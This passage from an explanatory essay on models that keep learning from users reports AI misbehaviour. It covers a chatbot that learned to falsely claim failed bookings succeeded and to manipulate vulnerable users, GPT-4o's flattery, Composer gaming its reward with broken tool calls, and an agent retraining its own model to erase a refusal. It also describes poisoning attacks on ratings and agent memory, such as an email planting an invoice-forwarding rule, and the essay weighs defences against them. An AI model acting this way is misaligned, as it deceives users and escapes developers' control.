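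For backdoors, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data, but the number needed varies with the behaviour. A patient person could supply even the higher number. Someone who sent four poisoned messages a day would reach 1,000 in a little over eight months, if the company kept them all for training and the effect of the earlier ones hadn't worn off by then.

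General degradation probably follows the averaging formula more closely. Trolls who want a chatbot to be rude about everything have no rare trigger to set their examples apart, so those examples compete with every polite conversation the chatbot learns from. The fixed-number results therefore give little reason to think that a few hundred trolls could make a popular chatbot rude in general, though they give more reason to worry about quiet attacks on narrow subjects.

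### Poisoning through ratings

Hostile users can attack a model through ratings, which look like the safest thing for it to learn from because users can't write the answers. Earlier attacks on ratings usually assumed an attacker who controlled both the question and the model's reply. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can only write prompts and vote answers up or down, as any customer can. The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to give a false answer some of the time, and upvotes that answer when it appears.

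Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model on individual upvotes and downvotes. For each rated answer, KTO calculates the ratio of the answer's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. Training raises this ratio for upvoted answers and lowers it for downvoted ones. The hostile votes came from contrived conversations, but they also affected the model's answers to plain questions on the same subject.

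The main experiments used Zephyr, a freely available model with 7 billion weights, and 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were hostile. One experiment concerned the "wag", an animal invented for the study. When Zephyr had to choose between two statements about wags, it chose the false one 5 per cent of the time before the attack and up to 65 per cent afterwards. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34 to 81 per cent. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

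The researchers also tried 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still preferred the false news 73 per cent of the time. They suggest that the hostile ratings all shift the weights in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and do little to reverse that shift. Backdoors have much the same explanation, except that they involve a trigger rather than a subject that ordinary ratings rarely cover.

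However, a model can choose a false statement from a list of two much more easily than it can come up with one unaided. The attack mostly failed on open questions about wags or the financial news. The model went back to its original answers even when 40 per cent of 5,000 ratings were hostile. It took 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000 to get false answers 16 per cent of the time, and no real company would have that many hostile raters without noticing.

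Computer code was the exception. After training on only 200 hostile ratings, the model wrote programs that skipped a standard security check in 60 per cent of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think this worked because Zephyr already knew how to write such programs insecurely and only had to start preferring to, whereas it had to learn about wags from scratch. Ratings may therefore be less effective at teaching a model new falsehoods than at bringing out bad habits it already has, and a coding assistant trained on code from the internet has many such habits.

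The training method also made a large difference. With Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers reported an effect of 11 per cent on the two-choice questions about wags and 5 per cent on open ones. This is much smaller than the KTO result, although they call the two comparable. Developers who want to learn from ratings might be able to remove much of the danger by changing how they train, without inspecting the ratings.

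### Poisoning stored memory

An attacker can poison an agent's stored memory without changing the model's weights or being a user. The agent reads web pages, emails and shared documents as it works, and its software saves some of what it reads. When the software retrieves an entry in a later session, the model treats it as prior knowledge.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might be fooled into leaking one invoice. An agent with memory could record the instruction as the user's preference and leak every invoice from then on, even after the email has left its context window.

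There are several ways for such an instruction to get into memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four:

- the agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something;
- it follows a standing rule to save whatever seems relevant;
- it summarises a long session when the context window fills up;
- it turns a task it has just finished into a procedure for next time.

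Researchers attacked two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, using only outside material. They could not access the agents' memory or pose as the user. On average, about half of the attacks succeeded. Agents that saved and reused more of what they read were easier to poison, but saving and reusing information is also how memory makes an agent useful. The researchers worried most about saved procedures. If a procedure contains a hostile step that causes no error, each later use looks like proof that the procedure works.

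Yang and colleagues followed single pieces of poison over longer periods. They built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, poisoned one thing the agent read, and let it carry on with its ordinary tasks. They repeated this with five memory systems that store information in different ways, such as lists of facts or linked notes, and found that all five were vulnerable. When the researchers tailored the poison to the memory system, its success rate rose by 2 to 31 per cent.

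Poison in an agent's memory can persist, meaning that the original entry stays there and the agent retrieves it again, or propagate, meaning that the poison gets into new entries. Propagation can happen when the agent acts on a bad instruction and then saves a record of what it did. Deleting the original entry would leave those records behind, so even stored memory can take a lot of searching to clean.

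Planting a backdoor in a language model's weights takes hundreds of poisoned documents, while a single sentence in an agent's memory can change what the agent does the next time the software retrieves that sentence. But an attacker has to poison each private memory separately.

Shared memory is especially risky because one poisoned entry can be enough to do harm and every user draws on the same memory. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker poisons an agent's bank of past tasks by sending it ordinary requests. The agent later uses those records as examples of how to handle new requests. The attacker can't edit the bank directly or alter what other people ask. Dash and colleagues left shared memory out of their study, so their success rate doesn't measure how far one member of a team could mislead the rest. Giving each user a separate memory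 would block this direct route, though *MemPoison* points out that attackers could still reach a private memory through web pages, documents and emails.

### Whether real users could do this

One objection to these experiments is that researchers can put poison wherever they like, which real users can't do. Anthropic makes a version of this objection, arguing that attackers have always found it harder to get any material into a developer's training data than to produce enough of it, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

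The objection is a good one for models that aren't trained further after release. Hu and colleagues say that data for the later stages of training is usually private and carefully chosen, and that earlier attacks on those stages assumed access that people posting on the web don't have. But a company that trains on its customers' sessions gives them some of that access, and the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* needed only an account.

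Even so, Hillel and colleagues made things easier for their attacker than a real company would. They simulated the hostile ratings and put all of them into the training set without filtering them. A real company might use only a small sample of its ratings, limit how many it takes from one account, or discard votes on odd conversations. Their most diluted test had one hostile rating for every 100 ordinary ones, and a popular service could have a far lower proportion. The attack also worked better with direct access to the data. When the researchers inserted their chosen answers themselves, the model gave the false answer to 93 per cent of open questions, whereas ratings alone had almost no effect on open questions about wags at the same dose.

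There is a similar dispute about memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls the assumptions behind several earlier attacks impractical because the attacker needed access to either the memory itself or the agent, which would require the user's login. It also criticises an attack through web pages because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times, so a memory system that deleted duplicates would have stopped it.

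The point about logins is convincing for a personal assistant but much less so for one that a whole company shares, where the attacker may have a valid login. It doesn't apply to the tests by Yang and by Dash, in which the poison arrived in ordinary material from outside. Dash and colleagues also list real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Security researchers reported these incidents, so they are better evidence that commercial products have the weakness than that criminals commonly exploit it.

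Nobody has publicly shown that an ordinary user poisoned a commercial language model's weights through its feedback buttons. That is weak evidence of safety, since hardly any company has released a model whose weights are updated from use, and a successful backdoor would be hard to see from outside. The experiments make it plausible that one determined user could shift a shared model's behavior on a narrow subject if the company kept most of that user's data and trained on it with little checking.

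Both Anthropic and Kim and colleagues point out that attackers are at a disadvantage because they have to place their poison before the defenders act. A company can therefore examine the data, and then the changed model, before any customer uses it. With live updates, the company loses that advantage and the attacker gets faster feedback. Someone who poisons a web page may wait a year to find out whether a new model has picked it up, but a user of a live learner could ask it a question the same afternoon and try again if the attack had failed.

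## How honest use can make a learning model less safe

A model that learns from its users can become less safe even if all of them are honest. People sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. Training on harmless material such as school maths can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and training on one narrow task can change how it behaves on others. A filter for hostile data would find nothing to remove in any of these cases, so in one respect they are a harder test of curation than poisoning.

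### OpenAI's flattering update

In the best-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and people had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice.

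OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

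OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't publish the signals or say how much weight each had, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified it, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

This was a batch update, and people supervised it at every stage. The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of its behaviour. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results with those for the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who try out each new model said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the test results than to the staff's impressions.

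The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get good ratings. A model that had learned to please people would therefore pass. Reading the training data more closely wouldn't have helped much either, since no single thumbs-up was false or malicious.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let bad behaviour block a launch even when other metrics look good, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These are sensible changes, but OpenAI gives no measurements in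 either statement of how well they work, and it concedes that its tests will never catch everything.

### How a reward can tip towards flattery

An invented example shows how little it takes. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the chatbot can answer candidly or flatter its author. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Users' ratings average 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the ratings make up a share *u* of the total reward and the primary signal makes up the rest, the totals are

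candid: 0.8(1 − *u*) + 0.5*u* = 0.8 − 0.3*u*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *u*) + 0.9*u* = 0.6 + 0.3*u*

The totals are equal when 0.6*u* = 0.2, so flattery earns the higher total when the ratings count for more than a third of the reward.

| Answer | Primary signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 25% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.68 |
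| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.72 |

The developer can make the flattering answer score higher without changing the weight of user ratings. Suppose that weight stays at 25 per cent, and the developer adds a third signal that rewards up-to-date facts and scores both answers equally. If the new signal takes 30 per cent of the total, the primary signal falls from 75 to 45 per cent. The candid answer's lead on the primary signal is then worth 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, and the flattering answer's lead with users is worth 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, so the flattering answer scores higher overall. Something like this would fit OpenAI's account of several changes that each looked good alone, though its real signals are surely more complicated.

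Every user in the example rates honestly. Those who gave the flattering answer 0.9 preferred it, so a company that removed every fake rating would get the same result.

### Users who can be manipulated

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested in simulation where such training could lead, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. They used language models to play its users, who weren't trying to corrupt it, and to rate its answers. They then trained the chatbot on those ratings with KTO, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down method used in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, and repeated the cycle over several rounds.

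Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users wanted support for something destructive, such as drug use or theft, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

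The booking result is perhaps the more worrying of the two, because it doesn't depend on users being gullible. A sensible person might approve of a lie they can't detect. If a company trained its model on ratings collected at the end of a conversation, it would record that approval before the customer got to the airport and could discover the lie.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the users in the drug and theft conversations more sensible, so that only 2 per cent still rewarded harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these remaining users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged only them, and it gave everyone else proper advice. In effect, the model had learned a backdoor triggered by a user's vulnerability, although nobody had planted one. The manipulative models often scored no worse than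 the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training throughout reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the models' scores on safety tests. For a company that relies on such tests, that is arguably worse than no remedy. Using a language model to find and remove problematic conversations before training worked somewhat better, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the language model did not detect.

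The experiments show what happens if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users do. The researchers built that tendency into their simulated users. They also concede that one of their four settings, in which the chatbot advises people who are unsure whether to try something harmful, is unrealistic. Real conversations may also contain fewer clues about who is vulnerable. Still, the basic mechanism is easier to believe because real users' ratings probably pushed GPT-4o, a much larger model, in a similar direction.

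### Reward hacking in a coding assistant

A model can raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. This can happen even with computer code, which should be a safer subject to learn from because a program either works or it doesn't. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases in Composer, the Cursor model that gets new weights as often as every five hours.

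Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any session in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so a failed task with a broken tool call earned no penalty. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those sessions and counting them against the model. In the other case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits to a user's code. Composer could avoid a penalty for a bad edit by asking a question instead, and it did so more and more. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

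Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch than simulations do, because people who need to get work done won't tolerate a model that cheats. They say each attempt to cheat in effect becomes a bug report. An A/B test gives their argument some support. After training on real use, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

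The argument works best when users notice a problem and are bothered by it. A programmer soon notices an assistant that constantly asks questions, but a lonely person may not notice flattery, or may enjoy it, and few programmers would spot a security flaw in code that runs. Cursor also made each of its two fixes after the model had learned the trick, and the company can describe only the tricks it found.

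### How new training erases refusals

A model can lose its safety training through catastrophic forgetting, even when users' ratings favour nothing harmful. A network keeps all its abilities in the same weights, and training it on maths, for example, changes whichever weights improve its maths. If none of the maths problems contains a harmful request, the training score doesn't drop when the model stops refusing such requests, so nothing in the new training preserves refusal.

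Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, measured how much of its safety training a model loses when it is later fine-tuned on ordinary material. They took language models with 2 to 7 billion weights and gave them safety training on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sounded harmful, included so that the models wouldn't refuse anything alarming. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative, or 10,000 programming tasks. Finally, they sent the models harmful requests from three test sets and used another language model to judge the replies.

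Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 66.0 per cent of those requests after the maths training, 46.4 per cent after the programming tasks and only 6.2 per cent after the film reviews. So the damage varies a great deal with the subject, and it would be hard to predict from reading the training data, which contained nothing harmful.

The researchers made these changes with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains an add-on. The safety training in the frozen weights evidently didn't keep the model safe while the add-on was attached. A developer could detach the add-on, but only after discovering the problem.

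### Replay and weight penalties

One remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of the old behaviour into the new training. The version that Alssum and colleagues recommend, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores harmful requests together with the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token. These scores contain more information than the text of a refusal, because they also record how strongly the model favoured each word over the alternatives. DER then minimises

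*L* + λ × average of ‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖²

where *L* is the error on the new task, *x* is a stored request, *z* is the list of scores from before and *f*(*x*) is the list that the model gives now. The model pays a price whenever its reaction to a stored request changes, and λ sets how high the price is.

A second remedy, Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), stores no examples during the new training. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old behaviour and makes the important ones expensive to change. EWC minimises

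*L* + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)²

where *w*ᵢ is the current value of a weight, *s*ᵢ is its value after safety training and *F*ᵢ is its estimated importance. If λ is 1 and the new training moves a weight by 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 for a weight with an importance of 10 but only 0.002 for one with an importance of 0.1. The new training should therefore make most of its changes where they do least harm to refusals.

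In the tests on Llama 2, replay did far better:

| Method | Harmful answers after maths training | Maths problems solved | Harmful answers after programming training | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Replay (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

With the weight penalty, the model still answered nearly half of the harmful requests after maths training. The penalty preserved safety better after programming training, but the model gained less than half of the intended skill. Replay kept the refusals almost intact and lowered the score on the new task by two or three percentage points. It needed only 250 stored examples for maths and 500 for programming.

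A less obvious drawback of replay is that the model may become too cautious. Alssum and colleagues tested this with models whose new training data included some harmful examples. After maths training with replay, the model refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. A third method, Learning without Forgetting, keeps the model's internal activity close to that of the safety-trained version. A model trained this way refused only 3.0 per cent of the harmless requests and was almost as safe as one trained with replay, but the method failed when the share of hostile data rose from a tenth to a fifth.

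These results are encouraging for honest data, but the models were small and their safety training was much simpler than a commercial model's. Replay also protects only the behaviour that someone thought to store examples of. Refusals are easy to collect, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before April 2025, so it may not have had examples of candour to replay either. This limit could also explain why safety examples helped Williams and colleagues so little. Their chatbot had learned to encourage particular people in private conversations, which probably looked little like the examples they mixed in.

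The biggest difference between these experiments and a system that keeps learning is the number of updates. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned each model once after its safety training. A model updated every five hours would go through about 1,750 updates a year. If each update removed 0.1 per cent of the remaining refusals, and nothing restored them, about 17 per cent of the original refusals would be left at the end of the year. Real losses might not occur at such a steady rate, but an update that looks harmless in a single test could still be part of a serious decline.

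### Whether larger models forget less

Some researchers think the field has exaggerated catastrophic forgetting. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that model size and broad initial training have greatly reduced it. Larger networks have more room, so new lessons interfere less with old ones. Developers already train language models in several stages on very different material, and the essay notes that this wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the one before. Even when a model performs worse on an old task, much of the knowledge often survives, and a little retraining can bring it back.

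This is a good reason not to assume that a large commercial model would lose its refusals as quickly as Llama 2 did. But the essay says only that size reduces forgetting, and there is evidence that refusals can weaken in large models too. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models and agents that improve by practising on tasks they set themselves. The smaller models' safety scores fell after this training, and so did the score of a model with 70 billion weights.

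Shao and colleagues also tested two 7-billion-weight models every ten steps during 200 steps of practice on coding problems, and found that safety declined gradually. A separate agent, which used a computer by looking at the screen, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before it trained itself, but afterwards it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites. No attacker took part, and the researchers note that safety fell even when the material the models had written for themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful.

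A short round of safety training afterwards raised one self-trained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below where it had started. Alssum's team got much better results with replay during training, which may mean that preventing the loss is easier than reversing it, but the two studies used different models and tests. Some of the models in the self-training study were base models, released without the usual safety training, so they had less safety to lose than a finished chatbot.

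Such training may not even need a person to start it. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported that a coding agent, told only to fix an application, had retrained the model that powered both the agent and the application. In one of the reported tests, the retraining erased a refusal. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the testers had planted that refusal, which concerned the names of fictional competitors.

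### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Besides forgetting, a model trained on a narrow task can seem to pick up behavior that nobody intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several chat models on answers to programming questions that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models went on to write insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general prompts. The effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model.

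Secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the researchers presented as educational, so the flaws themselves can't be the whole explanation. It seems to matter whether the person wanted flawed code, perhaps because a careless or hostile assistant would give it to someone who didn't want it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up, treats the effect as an erosion of the earlier safety training, which would make it related to forgetting. But forgetting alone would not explain why the educational version was harmless.

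If CodeBot learned from the suggestions that programmers accept, some of its training data would be insecure code that people in a hurry accepted because it runs. The log wouldn't label that code as flawed or educational. Betley's result raises the possibility that CodeBot would learn more from it than bad programming habits. But the researchers deliberately collected insecure examples, while CodeBot's log would also contain a lot of sound code. Shao and colleagues make the same distinction between emergent misalignment and the declines they found, which occurred without deliberate exposure to unsafe data. Betley's experiment is good evidence that narrow training can change a model's behavior more broadly, but much weaker evidence that ordinary use would cause this.

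The same kind of code was harmless when framed as teaching material, which suggests a possible remedy. A developer could in principle label flawed code as flawed before training on it. But someone would first have to find the flaws, and a company that could find them all might as well remove them.

### When an agent's own notes mislead it

Lessons stored in memory can also affect behaviour outside the task they came from. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent work through three rounds of standard software repairs and write down strategies that had helped. The agent ran on a model with 480 billion weights, which didn't change. The researchers then asked it to write malicious programs. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them, and the share of requests on which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

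A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for about its first 50 conversations. It then gave a refund to a customer who had no good claim to one, and the customer rated the agent highly. The agent began to associate refunds with high ratings, and by the sixtieth conversation its safety had collapsed. Memory can apparently change behaviour much more suddenly than training does, because one memorable success may be enough.

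The researchers also wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance, each making a shortcut look successful. In one medical case, reassurance and deep breathing had pleased earlier patients, and the agent recommended them to a patient who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed such shortcuts against someone's interests in most cases, and never did so without the histories. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so the results are weak evidence of how often honest customers would produce such a pattern by chance.

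When the researchers added a short instruction telling agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, the coding agent's refusals rose to 66.9 per cent and successful attacks on it fell to 13.1 per cent. Across the 40 histories, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The agents were still far less safe than they were with no memories, but deleting the memories would also discard whatever useful things the agents had learned.

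Optimising an agent's scaffold can also make the agent less safe. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the steps by which an agent solved programming problems. The method produced a harmless-looking procedure in which the agent made three attempts and combined them into a final answer. The agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The final step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a malicious request tended to be the most complete piece of malware. Adding an instruction to consider safety at that step raised the refusal rate to only 13.1 per cent.

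### Who chooses the lessons

During ordinary training, a developer decides what a model practises. If a task rewards cheating, the developer can repair it or drop it, and can add other tasks that teach honesty. When a model keeps learning after deployment, its employers and customers set the tasks, and they choose them to get work done. A sales team seeking sales or a support desk seeking high ratings has no reason to ask what else the model might learn from pursuing those goals. The developer therefore loses some control over what the model learns and much more over how those lessons generalise.

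People face the same pressures at work. A salesperson on commission may gradually become less honest without ever deciding to. But a problem in a shared model affects all its users at once, whereas salespeople develop problems at different times and in different ways.

A developer could keep some of that control by interleaving its own safety training with what the model learns at work, or by skipping updates from conversations that a monitor has flagged. Restricting what a model learns to written notes would let people read the lessons directly, but a reader might well have approved the coding agent's repair strategies, since advice on fixing bugs doesn't look like permission to write malware. It is also unclear how well these measures would work over months of use. The refund agent had only 100 conversations, and it would have passed a safety test after the first 50.

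## What human and automated curation can filter out

The argument from unchecked data has two premises. The first is that only human curation and supervision reliably keep bad data out. The second is that a system learning from its users takes in more data than people can check, which is true if checking means reading every item. The first premise is harder to judge because curation includes several different jobs.

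### Six jobs in curation

Suppose CodeBot's developer wants to train it on customers' sessions. People could help in six ways:

| Job | What a person decides | Does the work grow with the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Which products or customers to learn from | No |
| Writing rules | What counts as abuse, a duplicate or a private detail | No |
| Removing items | Whether one session stays in | Yes |
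| Labelling | Whether one answer was good | Yes |
| Auditing | Whether a sample contains anything the rules missed | Only if the sample grows |
| Approving updates | Whether the new version should replace the old one | No, but it grows with the number of updates |

A single decision about sources, such as learning from paying companies but not from free accounts, can apply to millions of sessions. Only removing and labelling may require a person to look at each item, and software can do much of both once somebody has written the rule. Approval is limited by how often people can review new versions. A committee that meets monthly can approve twelve versions a year, while a five-hour cycle like Cursor's can produce nearly five a day.

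In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for supervising AI in general. They separate people who correct single outputs, such as a radiologist fixing an AI-written report, from people who monitor the system's overall behaviour and have it retrained or redesigned. The second group can notice trends that the first can't, such as a rise in thumbs-ups for flattering answers.

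### How much people can read

If a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and a reviewer needs two minutes to read each one, reading them all would take about 333,000 hours a day. The company would need about 41,700 reviewers working eight hours every day. Reading a random sample of 1 per cent would take about 417 reviewers, which a large company could afford.

Suppose that 250 of the day's conversations are poisoned, the number of documents that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99^250, or about 8 per cent, so there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one reaches a reviewer. But on average the sample contains only two or three, and about 247 remain unseen. An attacker who knew about the audit could make up the loss by sending 253 conversations instead of 250.

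Sampling is therefore likely to detect an attack but will remove little of the poisoned data. How useful detection is depends on what the company does next. If one account sent all 250 conversations, a reviewer who finds one can look up the rest and remove them all. If 250 accounts sent one each, the reviewer can't use the account to find the others. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every poisoned conversation they read. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance of catching any falls from 92 to 22 per cent.

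An audit also has to be hard to predict. Kim and colleagues argue that fixed filters encourage attackers to write material that scores just below the threshold. They propose treating audits as a game in which the defender commits to an inspection plan and the attacker learns something about it before choosing a target. The US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to schedule patrols. For training data, the defender would randomize the checks but inspect contributions that strongly influence the model more often. The 417 reviewers might then read more conversations about drug doses and fewer about birthday poems. Kim and colleagues haven't tested the idea on training data, and they concede that each contribution's influence would be hard to estimate in a real pipeline.

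### How well automatic filters work

A content classifier is a program that scores each item by how suspicious it looks. The developer typically trains it on examples that people have labelled, chooses a threshold, and removes everything that scores above it. A few thousand human labels can thus be enough to filter millions of items. A stricter threshold catches more bad items but also discards more good ones, so judging a filter requires both its miss rate (the share of bad items it keeps) and its false-positive rate (the share of good items it removes).

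*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for collections of images paired with text. The filter uses no labelled examples of poisoned data. It looks for patterns across the whole collection, such as an uncommon phrase that repeatedly appears beside unrelated pictures, on the assumption that an attacker must repeat an association for a model to learn it. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4 per cent of the poisoned items and 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. The best rival filter removed 46.9 per cent of the poisoned items and 23 per cent of the clean ones.

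At TraceGuard's rates, the imaginary chatbot company would remove 246 of its 250 poisoned conversations and 540,000 honest ones, or about 2,200 honest conversations for each poisoned one. A company with plenty of data might accept that. But the filter would probably do much worse, because only 0.0025 per cent of the company's 10 million conversations are poisoned. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in one attack, their filter missed it at all four rates they tried below 5 per cent. It also removed between 5 and 20 per cent of collections that contained no poison.

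A filter that catches most of the poison may still not stop an attack. In one case, TraceGuard removed 91 per cent of the poison, and the attack still succeeded 94 per cent of the time, about as often as with no filter. In a separate check, the researchers removed only the poison that the filter had found, and the attack succeeded 79 per cent of the time. When they removed all the poison, the rate fell to less than 2 per cent, so the few examples the filter missed were evidently enough for the attack to work.

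Filters for text that a model reads during use have similar problems, which matters for stored memory. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) studied filters that screen documents before they reach a language model. One widely used test attack copies its target question word for word at the top of each poisoned document, so a filter can score well by spotting the question. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, the search software still retrieved 93 per cent of the documents, but the miss rate of RAGuard, a published filter they had rebuilt, rose from 19 to 76 per cent. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate for the threshold in use.

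Another of their experiments shows how fragile a threshold can be. They padded poisoned medical documents to a normal length with shuffled words, and the share of poison that their own filter missed rose from zero to 98.6 per cent. The filter still scored a poisoned document higher than a clean one about 95 per cent of the time. With a new threshold that allowed 5 per cent false positives, it missed 32 per cent. So a filter needs regular maintenance, especially when the data keeps changing. If users start writing longer messages, last month's threshold may be wrong even without an attack.

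### Learning whom to trust

A company can also judge data by who sent it. Meta studied this in 2022, when it opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public. Paid reviewers rated 31 per cent of a sample of users' messages as poor, and 42 per cent of the poor ones as rude or inappropriate. That is about 13 per cent of the sample, so Tay was not unusual in attracting abuse.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways of separating helpful users from trolls. They trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users who contributed about ten messages each. Half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. The classifier misclassified 31 per cent of a clean test set, compared with 4 per cent when every user was honest.

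To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts. They trained a checking model on all the parts but one, had it predict the labels in the part it hadn't seen, and repeated this for each part. Dropping every label that disagreed with the prediction cut the error rate from 31 to 19 per cent. The best method also rejected everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, which cut the rate to 12 per cent. A perfect filter, which removed all the false labels and no others, would have cut it to 8 per cent.

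A gentler version gives each message a trust score:

trust = α*f* + (1 − α)*g*

where *f* is the probability that the checking model gives to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other messages, and α sets how much the message itself counts. Say two users each mark a doubtful message as safe, and the checking model thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they are right. The first user's other labels average 0.9 and the second user's average 0.3. If α is 0.5, the first message scores 0.75 and the second 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps one and drops the other, though the messages could be identical.

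The method needs most of the remaining data to be right. In this test about 40 per cent of the labels were wrong, which left enough good ones to train the checking model. The method failed against "gaslight trolls", who sent only offensive messages without obvious bad words and marked them all as safe. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 21 per cent against these trolls. None of the methods improved on that, and one that removed whole users raised it to 38 per cent. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because nobody had labelled such messages correctly, so the checking model had no good examples to learn from. Backdoors and false beliefs on obscure subjects are also hard to filter out because the data lacks correct examples to compare them with.

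The researchers also tried trust scores on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, and again found bad messages more accurately by considering each user's history. But they measured only how well the method found bad messages, and did not train a chatbot on the remaining messages to see whether it behaved better. They also did not establish whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of learning. An attacker could get round a trust score by behaving well for months first, though this would slow the attack.

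### Limiting what one user can change

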